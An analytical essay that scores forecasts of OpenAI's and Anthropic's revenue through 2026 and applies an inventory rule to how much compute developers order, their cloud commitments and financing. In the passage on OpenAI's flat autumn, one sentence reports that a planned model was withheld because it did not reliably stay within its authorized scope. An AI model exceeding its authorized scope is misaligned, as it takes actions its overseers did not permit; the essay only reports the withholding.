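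The disputed baseline affects Cotra's score considerably. She remembered it as about $4.5 billion, so her forecast assumed growth of about 3.8×. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of $24 billion, and the outcome would have been 1.3 times her forecast instead of 1.8 times.

For December 2026 she predicted $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from, and a fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November and Anthropic's at the end of October already add up to $131 billion.

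The forecasting site Metaculus also ran the 2025 question, as *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), and 13 forecasters gave an estimate of $29.9 billion. The estimate looks very accurate, but it may reflect revenue that the press had already reported, because it is undated and forecasters could update until the end of 2025.

### What the companies told investors

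OpenAI's revenue projections for the next year or so have been fairly accurate and slightly low, even though a company trying to raise money has a reason to exaggerate its prospects. It first projected $11.6 billion for 2025 and increased that to $12.7 billion by spring 2025. Its actual revenue for the year was $13.07 billion.

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, OpenAI projected in 2025 that its revenue would grow 2.3× in 2026, which implies about $30 billion. It booked $22.4 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. If its annualized run rate stays at $50 billion through December, its revenue for the year will be about $35 billion, about a sixth more than it projected, despite a poor autumn.

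Anyone who relied on Anthropic's cautious forecast would have been much further off. Early in 2026 the company reportedly expected growth of 4× or less, which would have brought its run rate to at most $36 billion by the end of the year. The run rate reached $81 billion in October.

The clearest overestimate is OpenAI's projection, reported by The Information, of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026, the year it began testing ads. The ad business launched in February and had a run rate of about $0.1 billion within six weeks, $1 billion at the end of August and $3 billion by about the end of November. If the run rate grew steadily between those points, ad revenue for the year would be roughly $0.9 billion.

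The projections that matter most for long compute contracts are for years that haven't happened yet. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at revenue of $100 billion by 2027 (Ma (2025), *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). By February 2026, the company's projection for 2030 had risen from $200 billion to more than $280 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which cites a person familiar with the matter. The Information questions whether anyone can take a revenue forecast for 2030 seriously. OpenAI's good record with one-year forecasts is little reason to trust its projections for four or five years ahead.

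### AI 2027 and its critics

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading developer automates AI research within a few years. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that developer's revenue at $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. Dean started from OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and assumed growth would slow from 4× a year to just over 3×. The projected slowdown was mild because Dean expected customers to pay high prices for agents that could do the work of remote workers.

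OpenAI came close to this path in 2025 and is falling about a fifth short of it in 2026. Dean also expected a run rate of $50 billion at the end of 2026, and OpenAI's run rate is almost exactly that. This match counts for less because Dean's revenue and run-rate figures for 2026 are inconsistent. A company that more than triples its revenue each year and takes in $45 billion in 2026 would end the year with a run rate of about $76 billion.

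*Comments on “AI 2027”*, a 2025 critique, called the $140 billion forecast implausible because it exceeded OpenAI's own forecast of $125 billion for 2029. The critic also thought the revenue estimates assumed a near-monopoly in agents, even though OpenAI had no large technical lead and selling to businesses is quite different from signing up consumers.

The critic was right that OpenAI would not monopolize agents. To book $140 billion in 2027, OpenAI would need its run rate to grow almost 5× a year from November's level. Anthropic would need growth of only about 2.2× a year from October's level, slightly less than its annualized pace over the previous three months. Revenue that seemed implausible for the leading developer is now achievable, though probably by a different company, and Anthropic's accounting makes its figure larger. The objection's weak point was that it treated a company's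 own projection as a ceiling.

The forecasting firm FutureSearch wrote parts of *AI 2027*, but its own forecast was much less optimistic. When OpenAI's run rate was about $8 billion, FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) gave a median of $39 billion for mid-2027 and an 80% interval of $11–70 billion. OpenAI passed the median in August 2026, about ten months early, and is still inside the interval.

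FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, explained his doubts in Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim*. He expected free rivals to limit ChatGPT subscriptions and price competition to limit usage fees from businesses, which could easily switch suppliers. He thought agents were the only credible route to very large revenue. FutureSearch calculated that agents would have to supply two thirds of OpenAI's revenue for the company to reach a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2027.

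FutureSearch picked the right product but expected it to sell much later than it did. Its median scenario had agents bringing in $3.7 billion by mid-2027, with no AI software engineers on the market. Schwarz also thought it very implausible that usage fees would grow into a $10 billion business, but Anthropic earned $13.1 billion from business usage fees in the first half of 2026.

### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

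When Epoch AI extrapolated the revenue trends of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two lines met in August 2026, at about $43 billion. The companies' actual run rates met around the end of March. By then Anthropic's had more than tripled in three months, to over $27 billion. OpenAI's stayed near $25 billion from February through the spring, according to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation*.

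Anthropic passed OpenAI four or five months earlier than Epoch AI projected, at about 60% of the revenue projected for the crossover, though the date was still within its 90% interval. Anthropic also passed OpenAI in recognized revenue, trailing by $4.7 billion to $5.7 billion in the first quarter and leading in the second.

Anthropic books revenue gross, which makes its lead over OpenAI look larger. In September, OpenAI's run rate was 40% higher when calculated on Anthropic's basis. If the same was true in the spring, Anthropic overtook OpenAI about a month later than the reported figures show. On Anthropic's basis, the two companies were almost level again at the end of September, with run rates of $70 billion for OpenAI and $71 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic then pulled ahead in October.

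The total was the larger surprise. At 2025's growth rate of 4.7× a year, the two companies would have gone from $30 billion to about $79 billion by mid-August. They reached $105 billion, and Anthropic accounted for about three quarters of the increase. Growth was fastest at the start. You and Bye note that the total nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took around four months to double again, though they warn against reading much into such rough dates.

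The pattern of sales fits their view that coding agents were the main cause. FutureSearch reports that Anthropic, which grew first, had 54% of the coding market to OpenAI's 21%. OpenAI's revenue surged later, growing by more than 20% in July alone. FutureSearch attributes the third-quarter surge to a backlog of business customers and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while consumer revenue grew only 20%. Each company grew fastest when its coding products were selling well, and this happened in different months, so general enthusiasm for AI is a less likely explanation.

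In an index by Ramp, a company that handles business payments, the share of firms paying Anthropic rose from 34.4% in April to about 41% in June, while the share paying OpenAI rose from 32.3% to 39.5%. Anthropic's gains did not come mainly from businesses abandoning OpenAI. Many firms evidently paid for both, and existing customers also spent much more.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

In early December 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's two flat months. If a run rate of about $50 billion was 20% below internal expectations, OpenAI must have expected about $62 billion. FutureSearch gives that figure as OpenAI's internal target for mid-2027, so the company may have brought its target forward by half a year after a strong summer. Extending Epoch AI's trend for OpenAI gives $61 billion for the end of November, so insiders with full access to the accounts forecast no more accurately than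 a trend line based on press reports.

The Journal's sources mainly blame the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Forlini quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, although he praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that customers did not increase their spending. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the Journal's report, adds that this was true of both consumers and businesses.

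Rivals' releases are another explanation, but some came too late. Google's Neon model, which Forlini reports is taking market share, appeared in late November, and Amazon's Ergo in December. Two events in September fit the timing better. Claude Opus 5.5, from OpenAI's main competitor, took first place in a widely used ranking of models on September 22. Six days later, OpenAI withheld its planned next release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

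Price competition may have contributed to the stall in OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6, half the price of Anthropic's Fable 5, and FutureSearch expected this to protect OpenAI's share of usage but reduce its share of spending. However, OpenAI launched that model in July, when its revenue was growing very fast, so low prices alone can't explain a stall that began in October.

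A general fall in demand for AI is unlikely, since Anthropic's run rate rose by about 14% in October. The stall could be partly a pause after OpenAI worked through its summer backlog. There may also have been some growth, since "about $50 billion" at both dates leaves room for a rise of several percent.

OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, which was before the stall. Its advertising business kept growing. In mid-November FutureSearch expected an advertising run rate of $1.8 billion in December and gave a 9% chance of $2.5–3 billion, but weeks later the run rate was already $3 billion. If the total was flat while advertising grew, OpenAI's other revenue may have shrunk slightly.

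Two flat months are still weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. OpenAI also missed monthly targets early in 2026 and stalled for several months, and then its run rate doubled by the end of September. FutureSearch's forecasts for mid-2027 show how easily such swings affect a forecaster:

- In June 2026, after the first stall, its median was $42 billion, which implied growth of about 1.6× a year.
- By November, after the surge, its median was $95 billion, which implied growth of about 2.8× a year.

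OpenAI overtook the June forecast within four months. The November forecast may be too high. A companion forecast by FutureSearch with the same median assumed that OpenAI would end 2026 at $63–68 billion, which would now require growth of at least 26% in December.

### The scores

The table compares forecast run rates with actual run rates, and forecast yearly revenue with actual yearly revenue. "Combined" means OpenAI and Anthropic, plus xAI in the survey and in Cotra's forecasts.

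| Forecaster | Date made | Method | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2024 | Company projection | OpenAI revenue, 2025: $11.6 billion | $13.07 billion | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | Spring 2025 | Company projection | OpenAI revenue, 2025: $12.7 billion | $13.07 billion | 1.0 |
| Survey median | November 2024–January 2025 | Mostly growth from a baseline | Combined run rate, end of 2025: $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
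| Cotra | December 2024 | Growth from a baseline | Combined run rate, end of 2025: $17 billion | $30.5 billion | 1.8 |
| Dean | April 2025 | Trend with slowing growth | OpenAI revenue, 2025: $14 billion | $13.07 billion | 0.9 |
| Dean | April 2025 | Trend with slowing growth | OpenAI revenue, 2026: $45 billion | about $35 billion† | 0.8 |
| Dean | April 2025 | Trend with slowing growth | OpenAI run rate, end of 2026: $50 billion | about $50 billion† | 1.0 |
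| FutureSearch | May 2025 | Judgment on each source of revenue | OpenAI run rate, mid-2027: $39 billion | about $50 billion† | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2025 | Company projection | OpenAI revenue, 2026: $30 billion | about $35 billion† | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | Company projection | Anthropic run rate, end of 2026: up to $36 billion | $81 billion† | over 2.2 |
| Epoch AI | Early 2026 | Trend for each company | OpenAI run rate, August 2026: $43 billion | just over $40 billion | 0.9 |
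| Epoch AI | Early 2026 | Trend for each company | Anthropic run rate, August 2026: $43 billion | $65 billion | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI | Early 2026 | Sum of the two trends | Combined run rate, August 2026: $86 billion | $105 billion | 1.2 |
| Cotra | Early 2026 | Judgment on growth | Combined run rate, December 2026: $110 billion | $131 billion† | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | 2026 | Internal target | OpenAI run rate, end of November 2026: about $62 billion | about $50 billion | 0.8 |
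| OpenAI | 2026 | Company projection | OpenAI advertising revenue, 2026: $2.4 billion | about $0.9 billion† | 0.4 |

†Provisional, from the latest run rates or an estimate for the full year.

The industry's total revenue was easier to forecast than Anthropic's, but not consistently easier than OpenAI's. In late May, Anthropic's revenue was about 80% above Epoch AI's trend for the company, OpenAI's was about 25% below its trend, and the total was 22% above trend. In August the total was again 22% above trend, although OpenAI had almost returned to its own. By the end of October the total was within about 5% of trend. The errors for the two companies partly canceled out, so a forecaster could have been roughly right about their combined revenue without knowing which would do better.

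Assuming slower growth made forecasts more accurate for OpenAI but less accurate for Anthropic and for combined revenue. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5× in 2025, and the same growth in 2026 would have brought it to $46 billion. The company instead assumed 2.3×, which gave $30 billion, somewhat closer to the likely $35 billion. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's slower alternative trend put the crossover in December, which was even further from the actual date than August. With a month or two left in 2026, the combined run rate of $131 billion is already closer to the $161 billion that the separate trends implied for the end of the year than to $82 billion, the most that the companies expected.

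Forecasters' ranges have been more accurate than their central estimates. FutureSearch's 80% interval from May 2025, Cotra's range for 2026 and Epoch AI's interval for the crossover all contain the outcomes so far. But these ranges were very wide. The top of FutureSearch's interval was more than six times the bottom, which gives little guidance to someone deciding how much compute to order.

The 16 rows contain far fewer than 16 independent tests, because they cover only two companies over two years, or four company-years at most. The survey and Cotra predicted the same outcome from the same outdated baseline, and most of the underestimates for 2026 missed the same surge in coding agents. If those agents had arrived a year later, many of the forecasts that now seem too low might have seemed about right, and the trends might have seemed much too high. None of the forecasts in the table was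 made much more than two years ahead.

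## Ordering compute before the revenue is known

A developer has to choose a single order for compute from a wide range of revenue forecasts. Data centers take a year or two to build, so the developer must order most of its capacity for 2028 by early 2027. Its customers commit to far less. For example, most of Anthropic's business customers pay only for what they use and can leave almost immediately, while some of the company's own commitments run until 2045.

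Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that he didn't know whether the company's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026, according to Sources' newsletter report *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. He called this spread of outcomes the "cone of uncertainty". If Anthropic bought too little compute, it would lose customers to competitors, and if it bought too much, it could go bankrupt. Its profit margins determined how large an error it could absorb.

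By the following October the run rate was $81 billion. This was probably well above what Amodei had thought likely, even though he knew Anthropic's sales better than almost anyone. He had not, however, given $50 billion as an upper limit.

### If growth comes a year late

In February 2026 Amodei gave an extreme example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing about 10× a year and had reached roughly $10 billion. At that rate it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A developer that trusted this trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. Amodei assumed a five-year contract, so the developer would owe $5 trillion.

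Revenue would reach only $250 billion by then if it grew 5× a year instead, and $100 billion if the growth came a year late. Amodei argued that the developer would go bankrupt in either case, and even with revenue of $800 billion.

The $800 billion figure depends on his assumption that the developer spends all of its expected revenue on compute, which leaves no margin for error. A developer that planned to spend two thirds of its revenue on compute could survive a 20% shortfall, but not revenue of $250 billion, so his conclusion still holds for the larger errors.

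Anthropic has nearly matched the first year of the 10× path. Its run rate needs to grow by 23% in the last two months of 2026 to reach $100 billion, and it grew by 14% in October. Anthropic looks much less likely to match the second year. If its run rate keeps growing at the same pace as in the three months to October, an annualized 2.4×, it will reach about $225 billion at the end of 2027, less than a quarter of the trillion-dollar order's annual cost.

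### Who decides how much compute goes to research

Amodei also gave Patel an illustrative example in which a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half of the compute to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models. Its profit is $50 billion, ignoring salaries and other costs.

The developer chooses the $100 billion in advance, but demand then decides how the compute divides. Each $1 of serving compute supports $3 of revenue, so the accounts for other levels of demand follow directly:

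| Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | –$25 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $200 billion | $67 billion | $33 billion | $100 billion |
| $300 billion | $100 billion | 0 | $200 billion |

If revenue is a third lower than expected, the profit disappears, but the developer has a third more compute for research. If revenue is a third higher, profit doubles, but the developer has a third less compute for research. Amodei concludes that a developer makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. On this view, a profitable year is little evidence of whether the business has matured.

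Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 fit this description. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost about twice the company's revenue in the first half of 2025, but 55% of revenue a year later. Anthropic attributes the change to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to.

Anthropic was also short of compute. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster during peak hours to shift some demand to quieter times. Amodei had said in the February interview that Anthropic's orders would cover strong growth but not a full 10×, so a shortage was likely once revenue growth came close to that rate.

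The accounts leave out the option of buying more compute at short notice when a developer runs short, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, when it spent $5.0 billion this way. This protects both customers and research, but compute bought at short notice costs more, which contributed to Anthropic's operating loss that quarter.

How long a delay can a developer survive? In the illustrative accounts, revenue has to reach two thirds of the forecast to cover the compute bill. If revenue is growing by a factor of g each year, it falls short by that much when it arrives late by:

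delay in years = ln 1.5 ÷ ln g

This is about two months for growth of 10× a year, four and a half months for 3× and seven months for 2×. A fast-growing developer therefore needs much more accurate timing than a slow-growing one with the same margins.

### The inventory rule

Retailers face a similar problem when they order goods before they know how many they will sell. The standard solution is the newsvendor rule, named after a newspaper seller who must order each morning's papers in advance. The rule uses the cost of ordering one unit too few (Cu) and the cost of ordering one too many (Co). Cu is the profit on the lost sale. Co is what the seller paid for the extra unit, less anything that unit can still earn.

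Suppose the seller has ordered Q units and is considering one more. Let F be the probability that demand is below Q. The extra unit then loses Co with probability F and gains Cu with probability 1 − F. The seller should keep adding units until the expected loss equals the expected gain:

F × Co = (1 − F) × Cu, so F = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

The best order is therefore a quantile of demand, the level that demand will stay below with probability F. In Amodei's accounts, $1 of compute supports $3 of revenue. Ordering $1 too little compute loses $2 of profit, while ordering $1 too much wastes that $1, so Cu = 2, Co = 1 and F = 2/3.

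Suppose the median forecast is that customers will need $50 billion of serving compute, and one standard deviation is a factor of two either way, from $25 billion to $100 billion. If the logarithm of demand follows a bell curve, two thirds of outcomes lie below a point 0.43 standard deviations above the median:

$50 billion × 2^0.43 ≈ $67 billion

The developer should order about a third more compute than it expects to need for serving customers. Research compute would be extra. The next table compares this order with other orders under the same assumptions.

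| Serving compute ordered | Chance it covers demand | Expected profit | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 16% | $47 billion | 0.5% |
| $50 billion | 50% | $72 billion | 6% |
| $67 billion | 67% | $76 billion | 12% |
| $100 billion | 84% | $66 billion | 28% |

Expected profit changes little when the order is close to the size that maximizes it. Ordering $50 billion of compute instead of $67 billion lowers a developer's expected profit by about 5% but halves its chance of a loss, so even a mild dislike of losses would justify the smaller order.

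The size of the order depends on several assumptions that Amodei's accounts leave out:

| Assumption | Cu | Co | Quantile | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 2 | 1 | 67% | $67 billion |
| Unused compute does research worth half its cost | 2 | 0.5 | 80% | $90 billion |
| Each unused dollar adds $1 of expected bankruptcy costs | 2 | 2 | 50% | $50 billion |
| Extra compute is available later at a 50% higher price | 0.5 | 1 | 33% | $37 billion |

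The last row matters because a short-term market makes a shortage less expensive. A developer that can always buy extra compute only has to pay a higher price to keep the customer, so it should order less than the median in advance. But it can't count on such a market when every developer is short at once. In September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for small data centers of 20–30 megawatts because their gigawatt-scale projects were running late, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026).

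The size of the order also depends on margins. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for each $1 it spent serving customers. At that ratio, the quantile rises to 85% and the order to about $103 billion. Both figures are somewhat too high, because Anthropic books its revenue gross.

The first few billion dollars of unused compute only reduce profit, and the danger of bankruptcy comes when the developer can no longer pay its bills. A limit on how much compute the developer orders therefore represents this risk better than a fixed cost per unused dollar. Amodei told the DealBook audience that Anthropic wanted to buy an amount it could be confident about "even in the 10th percentile scenario". EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) interprets this as making sure the company could still pay its bills if growth were that low.

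In the example, the 10th percentile of demand is $21 billion of serving compute, which would bring in $62 billion of revenue. A developer that followed Amodei's test and had no savings could therefore order up to $62 billion of compute, including compute for research. The developer in his illustrative accounts ordered $100 billion, so if demand came in at the 10th percentile, it would need $38 billion from savings or lenders.

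Greater uncertainty moves the two results in opposite directions. If one standard deviation is a factor of three instead of two, the newsvendor order rises from $67 billion to $80 billion, because the developer could miss out on more demand. The amount it could pay for at the 10th percentile falls from $62 billion to $37 billion. Greater uncertainty is therefore a reason to buy more compute if the developer can survive a bad year, and otherwise to buy less.

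Using spare capacity for research does little to ease the second problem. A better model may earn more next year, but the cloud company's rent is due now. Research also returns less per dollar as spending grows. Amodei told Patel that returns to training compute are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling adds about the same improvement. Raising research spending from $50 billion to $70 billion would give only about half the gain of a doubling.

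### What Anthropic owes and what its customers owe

Kahn reported that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus shows at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Kahn also reported that, as of June, customers had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of future service from Anthropic, which makes the cloud commitments about 44 times as large.

This ratio overstates Anthropic's exposure, because the $10.8 billion counts only what customers must buy, and most of them have no minimum. It equals just two months of revenue at July's run rate. So far customers have chosen to buy more. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, which means existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers had each spent over $1 million in the past year, so losing any one of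 them would matter little. But a better or cheaper rival model could draw away many of them at once.

Anthropic has tried to narrow the mismatch by offering businesses lower token prices in return for multi-year contracts with minimum spending. These contracts move some of the risk to customers, but they also reduce the revenue Anthropic earns from each unit of compute.

Some of the supplier contracts bind the company much more firmly than others. The table combines terms from Zinner with the amended amounts in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

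| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for parts it never delivers |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

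Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly over the life of each contract, that minimum is about $36 billion a year, less than half of Anthropic's run rate in October. The actual payments probably start lower and rise, because Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity. If a data center is late, the payments for it are delayed too.

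The SpaceX contracts are much easier to leave. Anthropic first agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion, according to Verdict. It later expanded the arrangement to about $3.1 billion a month. The periods when neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would owe at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onward, rather than the full $120.5 billion. Kahn's total of "at least" $475 billion includes the full amount, so at most about $355 billion of it is firm.

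SpaceX can cancel on the same terms. It could take back the capacity if its own developer, xAI, needed it or another customer offered more. Because either side can easily leave, the contract protects Anthropic against low demand but gives it little protection against a compute shortage.

Anthropic's total commitments have kept growing. The November 10 amendment to its prospectus puts all purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) notes that this includes an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that had not started by the end of September. Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and others depend on the landlord getting permits or financing.

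The payment dates matter more than the total. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year starting October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with almost all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, the remaining payments through 2030 average about $117 billion a year.

October's run rate of $81 billion would just cover the first year's commitments, with about $10 billion left for salaries and everything else, but it would not cover the later years' commitments. To keep compute at two thirds of revenue, the ratio in Amodei's accounts, Anthropic would need about $176 billion a year to support $117 billion of compute. Its forecast of $190–200 billion for 2028 would be enough. Anthropic's revenue must therefore roughly double to support its existing contracts, which is a far smaller bet than the trillion-dollar order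 Amodei warned against. The company will almost certainly sign more contracts, though. AIStockWire traced $245 billion in contracts that it signed or amended after June.

### OpenAI's changing totals

The figures for OpenAI's compute plans come from the company's statements, press reports and outside counts, and they measure slightly different things.

| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
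| Before February 2026 | over $1.4 trillion | Infrastructure commitments "in the coming years" |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | Planned compute spending by 2030 |
| July 2026 | about $856 billion | Computing power and infrastructure, 2026–2030 |
| November 2026 | $730.4 billion | Signed contracts that AIStockWire could identify |

Fortune reported the first two figures. Some of the drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion may be spending after 2030, because the first figure had no stated end date. The July figure comes from a presentation for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, calculates that it is 43% higher than February's and warns that it may include more kinds of infrastructure. OpenAI's revenue surged that summer, so at least part of the increase was probably real.

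The same presentation projected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a constant rate between those years, it would total about $760 billion over the five years, less than the $856 billion for compute and infrastructure alone. OpenAI's plan therefore needs outside money even if its revenue forecast is right. Anthropic could pay the amounts it has signed for from revenue if its own forecast is right.

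AIStockWire's count allows a rough comparison of the two companies' contracts at face value, excluding data center leases. OpenAI's contracts total $730.4 billion, about 15 times its revenue run rate, and Anthropic's total $671.5 billion, about eight times its run rate. If OpenAI counted revenue the way Anthropic does, its contracts would be about ten times its run rate.

It is harder to compare how binding the contracts are. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. For OpenAI, $42.4 billion is partly cancelable, and the public documents don't give the terms for the other $688 billion. OpenAI has no public prospectus, so most of what outsiders know comes from its suppliers. Its largest contracts are with Oracle, for about $300 billion, and Microsoft, for $250 billion. If OpenAI can cancel or postpone much of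 its committed spending, it is taking a smaller risk than Anthropic for each dollar it has signed, but the risk is considerably larger if it can't.

### Selling spare capacity

A developer that can't cancel its order may be able to rent out the compute it doesn't use. In the inventory rule, resale lowers Co. If a developer can recover 50 cents per dollar of unused compute, it should order $90 billion instead of $67 billion, the same as if the unused compute did research worth half its cost. Resale protects better against bankruptcy than research does, because it brings in cash at once.

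Several companies already sell capacity this way. xAI rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, its direct competitors. In July 2026, Meta was building a cloud business to sell compute it didn't need (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that brokers had seen AI startups quietly looking for buyers. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, a summary by Faisal (2026), reports that one was a well-known startup earning tens of millions of dollars a month and that prices for multi-year rentals were falling.

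These startups had too much compute only a few months after Anthropic paid extra to get more. Forecast errors at different developers partly cancel out, so one company's surplus can cover another's shortage. Errors in the revenue forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic also partly cancelled out when the two companies' revenue was combined.

Resale offers much less protection if demand falls short across the whole industry. Every developer would try to sell at the same time to a shrinking group of buyers, so the resale price would be lowest when a developer most needed the money. OpenAI and Anthropic hold 89% of the $1.57 trillion in contracts that AIStockWire tracks, so if either had a large surplus, few companies other than its rival could absorb it. A developer that uses today's resale prices to justify a larger order would underestimate Co.

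### Why not buy far more?

Patel thought Amodei's caution was hard to reconcile with his forecast for AI. Amodei expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across many fields. He gave a 90% chance that this would happen within ten years and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take only one to three years. Patel argued that such a system would be worth trillions of dollars a year, and that someone who expected it so soon should want the largest data center they could get.

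Amodei replied that he was much less sure about revenue than about the technology. He thought the trillions in revenue might arrive one or two years after such a system exists, though he could imagine it taking five. Businesses have to approve new software and change how they work. A model might discover a cure quickly, but companies would still have to test it, get it approved and manufacture it.

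Patel didn't think the developer needed to wait for customers. If drug companies were slow to adopt the AI, it could start companies of its own or work on improving AI. Amodei questioned whether $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed there would be some gain but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first, because a forecast that was off by one year would be enough to bankrupt it.

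Their disagreement depends on how long the delay is and who would pay for it. Suppose a developer orders $1 trillion of compute a year for five years and expects it to support $1.5 trillion of revenue a year, the ratio in Amodei's accounts. If revenue grows 10× a year but reaches that level a year late, first-year revenue is $150 billion and the developer is $850 billion short. It then makes a profit of $500 billion a year for four years. Over the five years it makes $1.15 trillion, but only if someone lends it $850 billion to get through the first year. That is six times the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised in total by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

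With a two-year delay, revenue is $15 billion in the first year and $150 billion in the second. The contract as a whole loses $335 billion, so even a lender willing to wait could not make it profitable. Patel's case for a far larger order is therefore strong if revenue would follow the technology within about a year and lenders agreed, but weak if the delay could plausibly be two years or more, which is within the range Amodei gave. Amodei can therefore expect very powerful AI soon and still refuse the order without contradicting himself.

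Amodei also pointed out that the industry could not produce $10 trillion of compute, another figure they discussed, by 2027. He estimated that the industry was building 10–15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and that this would triple each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, the capacity built in 2029 alone would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year to use. He argued that the industry as a whole was therefore already building for the future he expected.

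This answers the objection for the industry, but Patel had asked about Anthropic, supposing that it might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, at $100 billion a year. Amodei said these numbers were too small but didn't give others. The commitments Anthropic had signed by November average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, not far above Patel's guess. Unless Anthropic signs for much more, its orders fit a forecast of revenue in the low hundreds of billions better than one in the trillions. In Amodei's slow scenario, revenue is in the low hundreds of billions in 2028 and reaches trillions by 2030, so a developer planning for it could still wait until 2028 to place the larger orders.

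If a competitor orders compute sooner and demand meets its forecast, a developer that waited would lose customers it might never win back. If demand falls short, a developer that had stayed solvent could buy the competitor's unused capacity cheaply.

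## How long outside money can cover the gap

AI developers and their suppliers can spend far more than they earn, as long as someone expects the revenue to come later. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were on track to earn about $20 billion. Other companies, mostly Amazon and Microsoft, were spending about $100 billion a year on data centers and chips for them, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website.

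Such a gap can open without anyone missing a payment, because a builder pays for a data center up front and collects rent over years. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn*. Suppose a cloud company builds a gigawatt for $50 billion and rents it out for $12 billion a year, which is within the range Amodei gave Patel. The developer renting it has to find only $12 billion in the first year. Even ignoring power and interest, the cloud company is $38 billion short after that year and takes over four years to recover its money.

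### Who provides the money

| Source of money | Forecast the provider relies on | If revenue falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Share sales | Very large profits many years from now | Shareholders lose money. The developer owes them nothing but may struggle to sell more shares. |
| Debt | Enough revenue to pay interest and principal on time | The borrower defaults, and lenders recover what the chips and buildings are worth. |
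| Supplier finance | Enough demand to keep the supplier's chips in use | The financiers lose money, and the supplier loses future orders. |
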